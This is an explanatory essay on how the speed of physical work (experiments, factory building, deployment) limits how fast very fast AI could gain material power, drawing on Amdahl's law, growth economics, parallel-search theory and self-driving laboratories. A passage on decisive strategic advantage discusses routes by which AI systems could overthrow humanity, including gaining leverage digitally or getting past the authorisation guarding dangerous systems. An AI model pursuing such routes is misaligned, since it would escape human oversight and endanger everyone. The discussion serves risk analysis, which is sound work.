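# How the speed of physical work limits what fast artificial minds can build

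## What does it mean for fast thinking to wait on the physical world?

Computer programs already do some kinds of intellectual work many times faster than people, and many AI researchers expect the gap to widen. But faster thinking does not by itself make concrete set, cargo ships sail or cells grow any faster. If an AI designs a new engine in an afternoon, a person or machine still has to cast the parts, and the metal takes just as long to cool. People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether waiting for physical work would hold a superior intelligence back for years or hardly at all.

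Software shows how fast artificial minds can build when almost no physical work is involved. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of a widely used JavaScript toolkit called Bun, had Anthropic's model Claude translate the whole program from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) puts the original at 535,496 lines and estimates that a small team would have needed a year to translate it. Claude took 11 days under his supervision. At one point 64 copies of the model were working in parallel, and output peaked at about 1,300 lines a minute. By 17 June, about six weeks after the first lines were written, Anthropic was shipping the new version inside its programming tool Claude Code. The computing cost about $165,000 at list prices, according to the developer Simon Willison (2026). The job suited a machine unusually well because Bun already had a test suite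 with a million checks that worked on either version, so the copies could check each piece by running it.

Factory construction has not sped up the way artificial thinking has. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast physical production might grow once AI can direct it, a new factory takes one to two years to build, though builders in a hurry have finished in under a year.

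*Latency* is the time between starting a physical step and having its result. A bacterial culture that needs two days to grow has a latency of two days, however much thought went into it. *Throughput* is how much gets finished per unit of time, and it can rise while latency stays the same. A laboratory with a hundred incubators can finish a hundred cultures in those two days, but no single culture finishes sooner. A *serial step* cannot start until an earlier one has finished, as when a crew has to let a factory floor harden before bolting machines to it. *Material capability* is power to act that depends on physical things such as factories, energy, weapons or laboratories. It includes a missile plant but not a drawing of a missile.

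The remaining term, *decisive strategic advantage*, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and means a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others if it chooses. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his requirement that the advantages be "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) emphasizes that the leader can keep its lead indefinitely. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale considers the closest historical analogue to be the early Cold War, when the United States alone had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several American hawks wanted a preventive war, but Eisenhower balked at the death toll, which helps show why Bostrom separates having such an advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale instead counts only a lead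 that its holder might plausibly exploit.

### A mind for which the world runs slowly

Bostrom calls an intellect that can do all that a human mind can do, only much faster, a *speed superintelligence*. The simplest example is a detailed copy of a human brain running as software on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would get through a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces the passage, which goes on to a friend dropping a teacup: at ten thousand times human speed, the fast mind watches the cup sink towards the carpet for several hours. (A fall of one metre lasts about 0.45 seconds, so an hour and a quarter would be nearer the mark. The point survives.)

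At a speed-up of 1,000, one day of waiting has the length of a thousand days, or almost three years. The same multiplication for some ordinary waits gives these figures:

| Real wait | At 100 times human speed | At 1,000 times | At 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 100 days | 2.7 years | 27 years |
| Two weeks (a slow cell culture) | 3.8 years | 38 years | 380 years |
| Three months (an animal experiment) | 25 years | 250 years | 2,500 years |
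| Eighteen months (a new factory) | 150 years | 1,500 years | 15,000 years |

It is uncertain which column applies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, assumes systems that work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on what powerful AI could achieve. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to be lethal, argue that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A transistor can switch billions of times a second and the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so they reach that figure even if the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in a row. Their argument concerns what physics permits on existing chips, given the right program, and is little guide to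 how fast the first very capable systems will run.

A mind at any of these speeds has good reason to prefer digital work, where an answer comes back in seconds and the next attempt can start at once. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom's chapter suggests that such a mind might cope with its slow surroundings by being virtual or very tiny. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what may follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) mention an older speculation about a society of digital minds living in a simulated world. As their world speeds up, the only change they notice may be that the physical world outside seems to slow down tremendously.

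However, Genewein and colleagues also point out that one can pause a digital mind for any length of time and resume it with its memory intact, so it might not have to experience the wait as fifteen centuries of tedium. The wait still matters because eighteen months pass for everyone, and rivals and governments keep acting during that time.

### Speed, quality and numbers

The effect of waiting on the physical world depends on how an AI is smarter than people. Bostrom distinguishes minds that think faster, minds that think better, and collectives that are powerful because they have many members. Amodei assumes all three advantages at once, in a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works much faster than a person, and runs in millions of copies.

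Faster thinking shortens the time between physical steps, but not the steps themselves. Suppose a chemist spends one week planning and analysing for every week that a reaction runs. Thinking a thousand times faster would cut the two weeks to one week and ten minutes, so the work would go only about twice as fast. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design, generalises this calculation.

Thinking better can remove steps altogether, because a better chemist runs fewer useless reactions. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, tried to put numbers on this. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates an agent that faces a pool of hypotheses, many of them worthless, and learns which are good only by testing them. The agent's intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β it picks the best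 hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share *r* of the pool is productive, the chance that a given pick is productive is

$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

and the advantage of one agent over another is the ratio of their two values of π. When good hypotheses are plentiful, *r* is near 1 and the ratio is too: anyone can find something useful. As they grow rare, *r* falls towards zero and the ratio climbs towards the ratio of the two βs. An agent with β = 0.9 can therefore never beat one with β = 0.1 by more than nine times, and in the simulated physical domain it won by 8.9.

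In Luuk's model, intelligence affects which test the agent runs but not how long the test takes. Luuk set that time at 1 unit in the digital domain and 100 in the physical one. Even an agent that chose tests perfectly (β = 1) needed 902 units to finish its physical research and 9.4 to finish its digital research, a ratio of about 95. That ratio follows almost directly from the assumed hundredfold difference, so it isn't evidence of how slow real laboratories are. The model also excludes the invention of faster tests, which Amodei expects of very capable AI in the longer run. For instance, a new test might use cells in a dish to learn what used to require live animals.

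Running more copies raises throughput, since a million copies can pursue a million separate questions. Amodei believes that many, perhaps most, of the major discoveries in biology are independent enough for this. Extra copies help much less when the steps must be done in order. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet, where a person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, but ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. The Bun port suited parallel work because different copies could translate its 1,448 files at the same time. At the peak, each of the 64 copies averaged about twenty lines a minute, so much of the speed came from the number of copies.

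Copies of an AI also need equipment. Amodei gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots. Copying an AI without adding equipment would likewise achieve little.

### Where a project can wait

Turning an idea into material capability can take time at four stages: learning what works, building the first plant, building more plants, and putting the product to use. An AI that has thought of a new battery that would double a military drone's range, for example, could face delays at each stage.

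A fast AI may think of a thousand promising battery materials, but to learn which ones work, somebody must mix them, charge and discharge the cells, and see which ones swell or catch fire. Biology is slower still. Amodei notes that cultures and reactions can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human trials years or even decades. Many experiments must also be done in sequence because each builds on the last, so Amodei thinks a major project may have a minimum duration that more intelligence can't reduce.

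Once a cell is proven, building a plant to make it has to wait for a site, a power connection, and machines that other factories must make first.

A single plant can make only a limited number of drones. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who doubt that racing to build human-level AI would be worthwhile, describe a view based on the history of earlier technologies. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, so a lead in AI is unlikely to turn quickly into dominance. Hardware and software also differ most in how quickly they can be multiplied. Forethought observes that developers can run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as they have trained it, whereas producing millions of humanoid robots will take years even after someone perfects the design. That could change if robots and factories made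 more robots and factories, a process called an industrial explosion. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could then double its output roughly every year.

The drones also have to reach an army that knows how to use them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report the sceptics' point that even the most brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production and be put into practice. Pimpale lists similar objections, that a new weapon may be hard to fit into existing forces and may malfunction when first used in the field.

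Bun went through all four stages in about six weeks. The learning stage was a trial on three files, followed by many test runs. The "plant" was the finished program, multiplying it meant letting people download it, and users had so little to adjust to that hardly any noticed. A physical project may also be able to skip a stage, for example if its backers can take over an existing factory.

### Why the length of the wait matters

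If it takes years to turn superior thinking into material capability, a lead in thinking may run out before its owner can use it. Rivals can develop comparable systems in the meantime, or steal one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that competitors who steal a model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, can catch up immediately if they have the skill to run and improve it. Governments can also see construction under way and react. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which catalogues 143 lines of argument about existential risk from AI, lists among the grounds for optimism the argument that physical constraints prevent a fast takeover and so give society time to observe, debate and respond. Only two speakers make this argument, while ten see no credible near-term path to superintelligence.

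Slow progress gives rivals time to respond, but a state that watches another build towards dominance may panic and strike while it still can. Rendall and colleagues recall that analysts since Thucydides have treated uneven growth, and the resulting shifts in power, as a cause of war. Slow progress also does not guarantee that the leader will fail to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo (2019) disputes the common assumption that it does in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*.

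If conversion is fast, others may have no time to catch up or respond. Forethought warns that a nation ahead in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage over the rest of the world. AI systems would also become able to overthrow humanity sooner, since many routes to a takeover depend on new physical infrastructure under AI control. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that dominating others would require a large advantage. They cite the Spanish conquistadors, who came to dominate other societies with relatively small advantages in technology and planning, and with the same kind of brain as the people they conquered.

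Some kinds of power may require no new physical work. Pimpale notes that a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium and a biological weapon requires a laboratory, while a cyberweapon requires only a computer. Luuk thinks the time needed for experiments would greatly slow any AI that must invent new physical technology, but that an AI could avoid this delay in two ways. It might gain decisive leverage by purely digital means, or it might get past the authorisation that guards a dangerous system that people have already built.

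## How much does a thousandfold gain in thinking speed shorten a whole project?

Suppose a company needs five years to develop a new jet engine. Three of those years go into thinking: calculating, drawing and arguing over test results. The other two go into casting parts and running them on a test stand. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster finishes the thinking in about 26 hours. The casting and testing still take two years, so the engine is ready after two years and a day. The thousandfold gain in thinking speed has made the whole project about 2.5 times as fast.

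To get the general rule, let the original project take one unit of time, let *p* be the share of it spent on thinking, and let *s* be the factor by which thinking speeds up. The physical share, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, while the thinking share shrinks to *p*/*s*. The speed-up *S* of the whole project is the old time divided by the new:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

As *s* grows, the term *p*/*s* vanishes and *S* approaches 1/(1 − *p*), a ceiling that no amount of thinking speed can raise.

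| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.46 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

For the jet engine, nearly all the benefit comes from the first tenfold gain in thinking speed. How much of the work is physical therefore matters far more than whether the first very capable systems think 100 or 10,000 times faster than people. If the project were 99% thinking, a thousandfold gain in thinking speed would make it about 91 times faster and cut the five years to 20 days. Software projects can come close to that share. Sumner ported Bun in 11 days, about 33 times faster than the year he thought a small team would have needed. By the formula, that is possible only if the machine could speed up at least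 97% of the year's work.

Engineers call the formula Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, although Amdahl (1967) contains no equation. He was arguing against computers built from many processors. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary programs went on housekeeping, such as moving data around, which apparently had to run in sequence. Amdahl thought designers might halve this share but were very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Housekeeping alone would then limit a parallel machine to between five and seven times the speed of a sequential one.

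### When steps overlap

Amdahl's law assumes that steps follow one another, so that an hour saved on any step brings the end forward by an hour. Most large projects run some steps side by side. For example, a factory might take 10 months to design and then 14 months to build. When the design work begins, other engineers start writing the specification for a large press, which takes them 2 months, and the supplier then takes 18 months to deliver it. The factory can open once construction is finished and the press has arrived. Design and construction take 24 months and the press takes 20, so the factory opens after 24 months. Design and construction form the *critical path*, the longest chain of serial steps, which sets the project's shortest possible duration.

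If thinking becomes instantaneous, the building is ready after 14 months, but the press arrives only after 18. The project shrinks from 24 months to 18, and the critical path now runs through the press. A manager who applied Amdahl's law to the 10 months of thinking in the 24-month schedule would have expected to open after 14 months, but the building stands empty for four more months until the press arrives.

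The time to opening, in months, is the longer of the two branches:

$$T(s) = \max\left(\frac{10}{s} + 14,\ \frac{2}{s} + 18\right)$$

At *s* = 2 both branches take 19 months. Doubling the speed of thought saves five months, and all further gains, up to infinite speed, save only one more month in total. The share of a project's time spent thinking is therefore a poor guide to how much time faster thinking saves, because it doesn't show which steps hold up the others.

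### Bigger projects and different projects

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, challenged the law on different grounds. He ran three engineering programs on a 1,024-processor computer at Sandia National Laboratories, and the serial part took between 0.4% and 0.8% of the time. Amdahl's formula limits the speed-up to roughly 110 to 200 at those shares, but Gustafson reported 1,016 to 1,021. He explained that outside academic research, people rarely use a bigger computer to run the same problem. They use a finer grid or simulate more steps, until the run takes as long as they are willing to wait. He therefore measured the serial and parallel shares of the running time on the fast machine. If that machine spends a share *s′* of its time on serial work and *p′* on parallel work, one processor would need *s′* + *p′N* units of time to do what *N* processors do in one, and that sum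 is the speed-up.

By Gustafson's reasoning, the jet engine project still takes five years, but more work gets done in that time. Two years go to physical work and three to thinking at a thousand times the old speed, which gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 1,000, or about 600 times as much work. The thinking alone would have taken 3,000 years at the old speed.

The two formulas are compatible. Amdahl's measures how much sooner a fixed task ends, and Gustafson's measures how much more work fits into a fixed time. A rival air force would have reason to worry about a much better engine even if it came no earlier. But the comparison with computing is imperfect. A finer grid makes a simulation more precise without new measurements, whereas designers who do 3,000 years of work based on two years of test results may run out of things to learn from those results.

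A good planner would also change the list of steps. The engine company could choose a design that uses castings already in stock, or one that needs fewer test runs. The factory's planners could look for a press that a supplier can deliver in six months, which would let the factory open after 14 months. Amdahl's law holds for each new plan, but *p* can change from one plan to another. Human planners may well run an extra test because it costs less than another month of analysis, so figures from their projects would make the physical share look more fixed than it is. Amdahl himself conceded that designers of sequential computers had overcome one bottleneck after another, though it was always hard to foresee how they would overcome the next.

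How far such redesign can go depends on what is holding the project up. Amodei suggests thinking about "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. He lists five factors that can limit these returns: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical laws. Particle physicists, for example, lack data. They have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Intrinsic complexity covers chaotic systems, such as three bodies orbiting one another, whose motion even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than present computers. The human constraints include the law on clinical trials and the fears that, in his view, have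 held back nuclear power. Amodei treats only physical laws as absolute. He expects the other four factors to hold intelligence back badly at first, but expects AI to increasingly find ways around them.

Amodei is most optimistic about biology, where he thinks roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress. He believes many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His best example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists had known about since the 1980s. Nobody realised it could edit genes for another 25 years, so in his view what biologists lacked was the idea. From this he forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, as quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering. The example offers some support, but a list of famous successes leaves out the equally clever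 ideas that also took time to test and failed in the laboratory.

Luuk's simulation does count the failures. In one respect it reverses Amdahl's law, because thinking takes no time for any agent and only tests take time. The simulated world holds 100 possible discoveries, some of which an agent can test only after making others. The agent tests one hypothesis at a time and spends time on each test whether or not it succeeds. Luuk compared an ordinary agent, which picks the best hypothesis 10% of the time, with a superintelligent one that does so 90% of the time. He ran each setting 100 times.

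In two of the settings, the agents start with 70 of the 100 discoveries already made. When Luuk added no worthless hypotheses, the ordinary agent needed 22 units of time on average and the superintelligent one 12.2, a ratio of 1.8. When he added three worthless hypotheses for every real one, the ordinary agent needed 97.8 units and the superintelligent one 13.1, a ratio of 7.5. The superintelligent agent was slightly slower in the second setting, but its advantage was four times as large because the ordinary agent wasted so much time. Luuk concludes that a large advantage over others need not mean rapid progress.

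These ratios depend heavily on the two levels of intelligence that Luuk chose, which cap the advantage at nine times. Against an agent that picks almost entirely at random, the same superintelligent agent was 23 times faster in the second setting. Several assumptions hold the smarter agent back. It can't run tests in parallel, each test gives only a yes or a no, and the length of a test is fixed, which Luuk calls the model's strongest structural commitment. Another assumption strongly favors the smarter agent, because nine times out of ten it can tell which untested hypothesis will turn out best. The simulation shows how a floor on project time can limit the gain from choosing experiments better, but we can't use it to estimate how high that floor is in a real laboratory.

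Luuk also added ten gates at which an agent had to wait for authorisation. In a digital setting, where tests are quick, the gates raised the superintelligent agent's time from 10.5 units to 51.5 and the ordinary agent's from 90.3 to 146. The superintelligent agent's speed advantage fell from 8.6 times to 2.8, as Amdahl's law would suggest, because a fixed delay lengthens a short project by a larger proportion than a long one.

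### Weak links

Engineers ask how long each step takes, while economists usually ask how much of each input is used. An economist would ask how far a firm could substitute thinking for machines, materials and laboratory time if thinking became almost free. The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0, a firm needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so extra thinking is useless without more of the rest. Between 0 and 1, extra thinking raises output, but only up to a ceiling set by the other inputs. At 1 and above, there is no ceiling, and enough thinking can make up for almost any shortage of the other inputs.

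Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2019. In slides summarising their argument, Jones (2025) writes that growth is held back less by what we do well than by what is "essential and yet hard to improve". Charles Jones calls such tasks *weak links*. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that a desktop computer now gives us 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

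Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much an economy would gain if some of its tasks became infinitely productive while everything else stayed as it was. If those tasks account for a share *c* of all costs, output rises by the factor

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-c}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

At σ = ½ the exponent is 1, and the formula becomes Amdahl's ceiling with a share of cost in place of a share of time. This is no coincidence. At that value the economists' equation adds up the reciprocals of what the different tasks produce, just as a project adds up the durations of its steps. For other values the results differ enormously:

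| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of costs (software in the US economy) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third of costs (all cognitive labour) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 70% of costs | 1.7 | 3.3 | 37 |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. On that assumption, infinitely productive software would add less than 1% to American output, and infinitely productive cognitive labour would add about 19% (their draft gives 18%, but the formula comes out closer to 19%). Their main evidence is studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. One survey of these studies found an average of 0.3, and more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. In their model these figures are upper limits on σ, because firms can also replace labour by automating new tasks. They also note that as computing became vastly cheaper, the share of American business income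 that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

None of this directly measures how well thinking can replace laboratory work. The historical estimates come from economies where people did the thinking, and a planner with millions of tireless designers may find substitutes nobody had looked for. Redesigning a project is a kind of substitution, and it takes time, so σ may be higher over ten years than over one.

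The 19% is also a one-off gain that assumes a fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti also model automation that spreads from task to task. If machines improve as they have across American private business since 1950, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite in the model before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

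*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously each takes weak links. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) gives them great weight, pointing out that AI will not create more land or natural resources and that organisations and politics may be slow to adapt. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) instead predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. The fastest scenario it attributes to Jones reaches 13%.

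The weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model are tasks that only people can do. Good enough robots would remove those links, but concrete would take just as long to harden. The model is about throughput, or how much an economy produces in a year, so it helps little in estimating latency, or how long a single project takes. Jones also warns that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks, since an attacker has to break only one link to do great damage.

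### A century of progress in a decade

The best-known estimate on the optimistic side comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They ask how much research effort it would take to fit a century of technological progress, at the average pace of the last hundred years, into ten years. Ten times the effort would not be enough, because researchers working side by side duplicate one another's work and because ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Their model includes both effects:

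$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha\, R^{0.75} A^{-2.4}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, *R* is total research effort, α is a constant, and the left-hand side is the rate of progress. To make progress ten times faster at once, *R* must jump about 21.5-fold. To keep up that pace while ideas get harder to find, it must then grow by 40% a year, or about 29-fold in a decade. The total increase is therefore roughly 600-fold. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year once it matches that of all human researchers, which makes it ten million times larger after a decade.

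That calculation treats research as pure thinking. To allow for laboratories and physical labour, MacAskill and Moorhouse split research effort into cognitive work *C* and physical inputs *P*, so that *R* = *C*^0.7 *P*^0.3. The 0.7 comes from labour's share of research and development spending. If physical inputs don't grow at all, the necessary increase in cognitive work rises from about 600-fold to about 9,300-fold. They allow for a 10,000-fold increase, which is a thousandth of the increase in their conservative scenario, and conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

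Much of this margin comes from how they combine the two inputs. A formula of that kind has an elasticity of substitution (σ) of exactly 1, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, and with 70% of research costs going to thinking, even infinite thinking would raise research effort only 1.7-fold, as the last row of the table shows. A 600-fold increase with a fixed stock of laboratories would require a σ of at least about 0.84. If σ were 0.3, the laboratories and their equipment would have to grow about 370-fold to achieve the same increase.

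MacAskill and Moorhouse expect physical inputs to grow as people, and then robots, move into experimental work. They also expect AI to get much more out of each experiment, since it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to deciding which ones to run. And they point out that average progress does not depend on the slowest field, since mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could together supply a century's worth of progress even if particle physics and medicine did not advance. This last argument works for progress in general but is weaker for industry or arms, because a country that needs new materials for its missiles must still wait for them to be tested, however far mathematics has advanced.

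A footnote to MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, based on a suggestion by the economist Phil Trammell, deals with experiments that must run in series. Researchers first do the work they can divide among themselves, so each additional researcher achieves less, until there is almost nothing left to do but wait for results. Under this assumption, the rate of progress grows only with the logarithm of research effort. Multiplying effort by ten million then raises the rate from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. That is about a 13-fold increase, only slightly more than the tenfold increase needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. The
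 calculation doesn't yet allow for ideas becoming harder to find, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that under these assumptions their case "no longer seems clear".

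## Can many experiments at once replace many experiments in a row?

Running a thousand tests at once raises a laboratory's throughput, and it also shortens the project if some of those tests would otherwise have been run later. For a simple search, we can calculate exactly how much time this saves.

Suppose a manufacturer makes a ceramic that cracks when the kiln gets too hot. The kiln has a million temperature settings, each test firing takes a week, and the engineers want to find the lowest setting that cracks the ceramic. With one kiln, they try the middle setting first. If the piece cracks, the threshold is in the lower half of the range, and if it survives, the threshold is in the upper half. Each week halves the range, so the search takes 20 weeks. With 99 kilns, they can test 99 evenly spaced settings in the first week, which divides the range into 100 parts and leaves 10,000 candidates.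 A second week leaves 100, and a third leaves one.

Each of these weeks is an *adaptive round*, a batch of experiments that run at the same time and whose results decide the next batch. With *m* tests per round, *r* rounds are enough to search *n* ordered settings if

$$(m+1)^r \geq n$$

| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 weeks |
| 99 | 3 | 297 | 3 weeks |
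| 999 | 2 | 1,998 | 2 weeks |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 | 1 week |

Going from one kiln to 99 saves 17 weeks. Adding the next 900 saves one more week, and so does adding another 999,000. In *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds*, Brânzei, Paparas and Recker (2020) proved that no strategy can avoid these diminishing returns, because reliably searching an ordered list of *n* items in *k* rounds takes on the order of *k* × *n*^(1/*k*) tests. A searcher with only one round must choose every test before seeing any results, so the tests have to cover every possible answer.

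### When early results decide the next question

The kiln search suits parallel testing because the engineers can list all million settings before they start. Running many experiments at once helps much less when each result determines where to look next. Huseynzade (2025), in *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing*, studies a trail through *k* lists of *m* entries each, where every entry gives the position to look up in the next list. Someone who follows the trail one step at a time needs *k* lookups in *k* rounds. To save a round, they have to read a whole list, since they don't yet know where the trail will enter it. Finishing in *d* rounds therefore takes exactly (*k* − *d*)*m* + *d* lookups. For 20 lists of 1,000 entries, going from 20 rounds to three raises the number of lookups from 20 to 17,003, whereas the same cut in the kiln search added only 277 tests.

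Those lists exist from the start, but in chemistry the next thing to test often hasn't been made yet. If a synthesis has six week-long stages with ten options each, a chemist who picks the best product each week finishes in six weeks after 60 tests. A chemist with unlimited equipment could try all million combinations and might find a better one, but would still need six weeks, because each stage starts with the product of the one before.

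Running many experiments at once can also fail to speed up a search when many variables interact. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, construct functions in which one large term hides all the others until the searcher has dealt with it, much as the worst fault in an engine can mask the rest. On these functions, a searcher who tests a huge batch of points every round is guaranteed to get no closer to the optimum than one who tests a single point per round, as long as the number of rounds stays below roughly the cube root of the number of variables. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many. Balkanski and Singer contrast this with choosing a limited set of items when each addition helps less than the last. For that problem, recent algorithms have cut the number of rounds from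 proportional to the number of items to proportional to its logarithm.

Mathematicians constructed these worst cases, and a real laboratory may face a much easier problem. An online comment on the idea that a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology overnight, *failure mode can be understood as trying to aristotle the problem*, asks whether theory of this kind could give a minimum number of actions and observations for such a feat. That number would be very useful, but calculating it would require knowing which results open up which further questions. For a technology that doesn't exist yet, the research is mostly meant to find this out.

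### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a *self-driving laboratory* as automated equipment combined with software that uses the results so far to choose the next experiments. One of the largest trials connected GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory in Boston. The goal was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, in which chemists make proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. The best recipe depends on dozens of interacting ingredients.

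In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a system in which GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells, each plate holding 78 different mixtures in four copies, plus controls. Robots filled the wells, incubated the plates and measured how much of a fluorescent protein had formed. GPT-5 then used the data to design the next batch. The system completed six rounds in six months, with 32 to 146 plates per round, for a total of 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures. Counting all tests, the total was more than 580 plates and about 36,000 mixtures. The cost of the protein fell to $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier recipe.

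The usual incubation took 20 hours, so incubating the 29,527 mixtures one after another would have taken 67 years. Testing many at once avoided most of that wait. Six rounds of 20 hours add up to only five days, and even if the plates in a round did not all incubate together, most of the six months went on other things. Between rounds, staff altered stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them accurately, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, switched to a different DNA template and improved how they prepared the cell extract. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each. A faster thinker would have saved little of that time, though better-organised supplies and handling might have saved a great deal. We can therefore infer little from this laboratory's pace about the fastest pace that biology permits.

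It is also hard to say how much the rounds themselves contributed, because performance jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained internet access, data-analysis tools and a paper describing the earlier record, and the better extract and DNA came in at the same time. From there, it needed three rounds to set the new record, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). The $698 figure was calculated from the earlier group's published results, not measured in a side-by-side test. The recipes were also tuned to one protein. When Smith and colleagues tried one recipe on twelve other proteins, only six formed in amounts large enough to see with a standard laboratory stain.

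The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders. Its robots mix the ingredients, heat them in one of four furnaces and grind the product for X-ray analysis. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lab tried 355 recipes in 17 days and made 41 of 58 target compounds. For each target, software trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes. Only if those failed did a learning algorithm use the results to design more. The initial recipes produced 35 of the 41 compounds, and the later ones produced the other six. Most of the success therefore came from trying many recipes chosen in advance, and from the decades of work by human chemists that those recipes drew on.

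Other chemists soon disputed that the compounds were new. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined each product and concluded that none was new. The predictions assigned each element its own position in the crystal, but in real crystals different elements often share positions at random. They argued that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder, and that the software used to analyze the X-ray patterns was not reliable enough to detect it.

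Szymanski and colleagues then reanalysed the patterns by hand. In an *Author Correction*, they stood by 36 of 40 identifications, called the other four inconclusive, and explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the amended result as 36 compounds from 57 targets. The critics were largely right about novelty, but the two groups still disagree about what many of the powders are. The experiments took 17 days, and the correction came out more than two years after the paper. Misreadings are especially harmful in a laboratory that picks its next experiments from its own results, because each one also misdirects the next round.

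The A-Lab now gets through its cycle about 100 times faster than a human researcher, according to Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, though a jammed rack can halt it until a student logs in. Other laboratories report gains of various sizes:

- *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a search for a catalyst that turns carbon dioxide into propylene. The equipment tested 30 catalysts in two hours, and the search took five weeks instead of an estimated 60.
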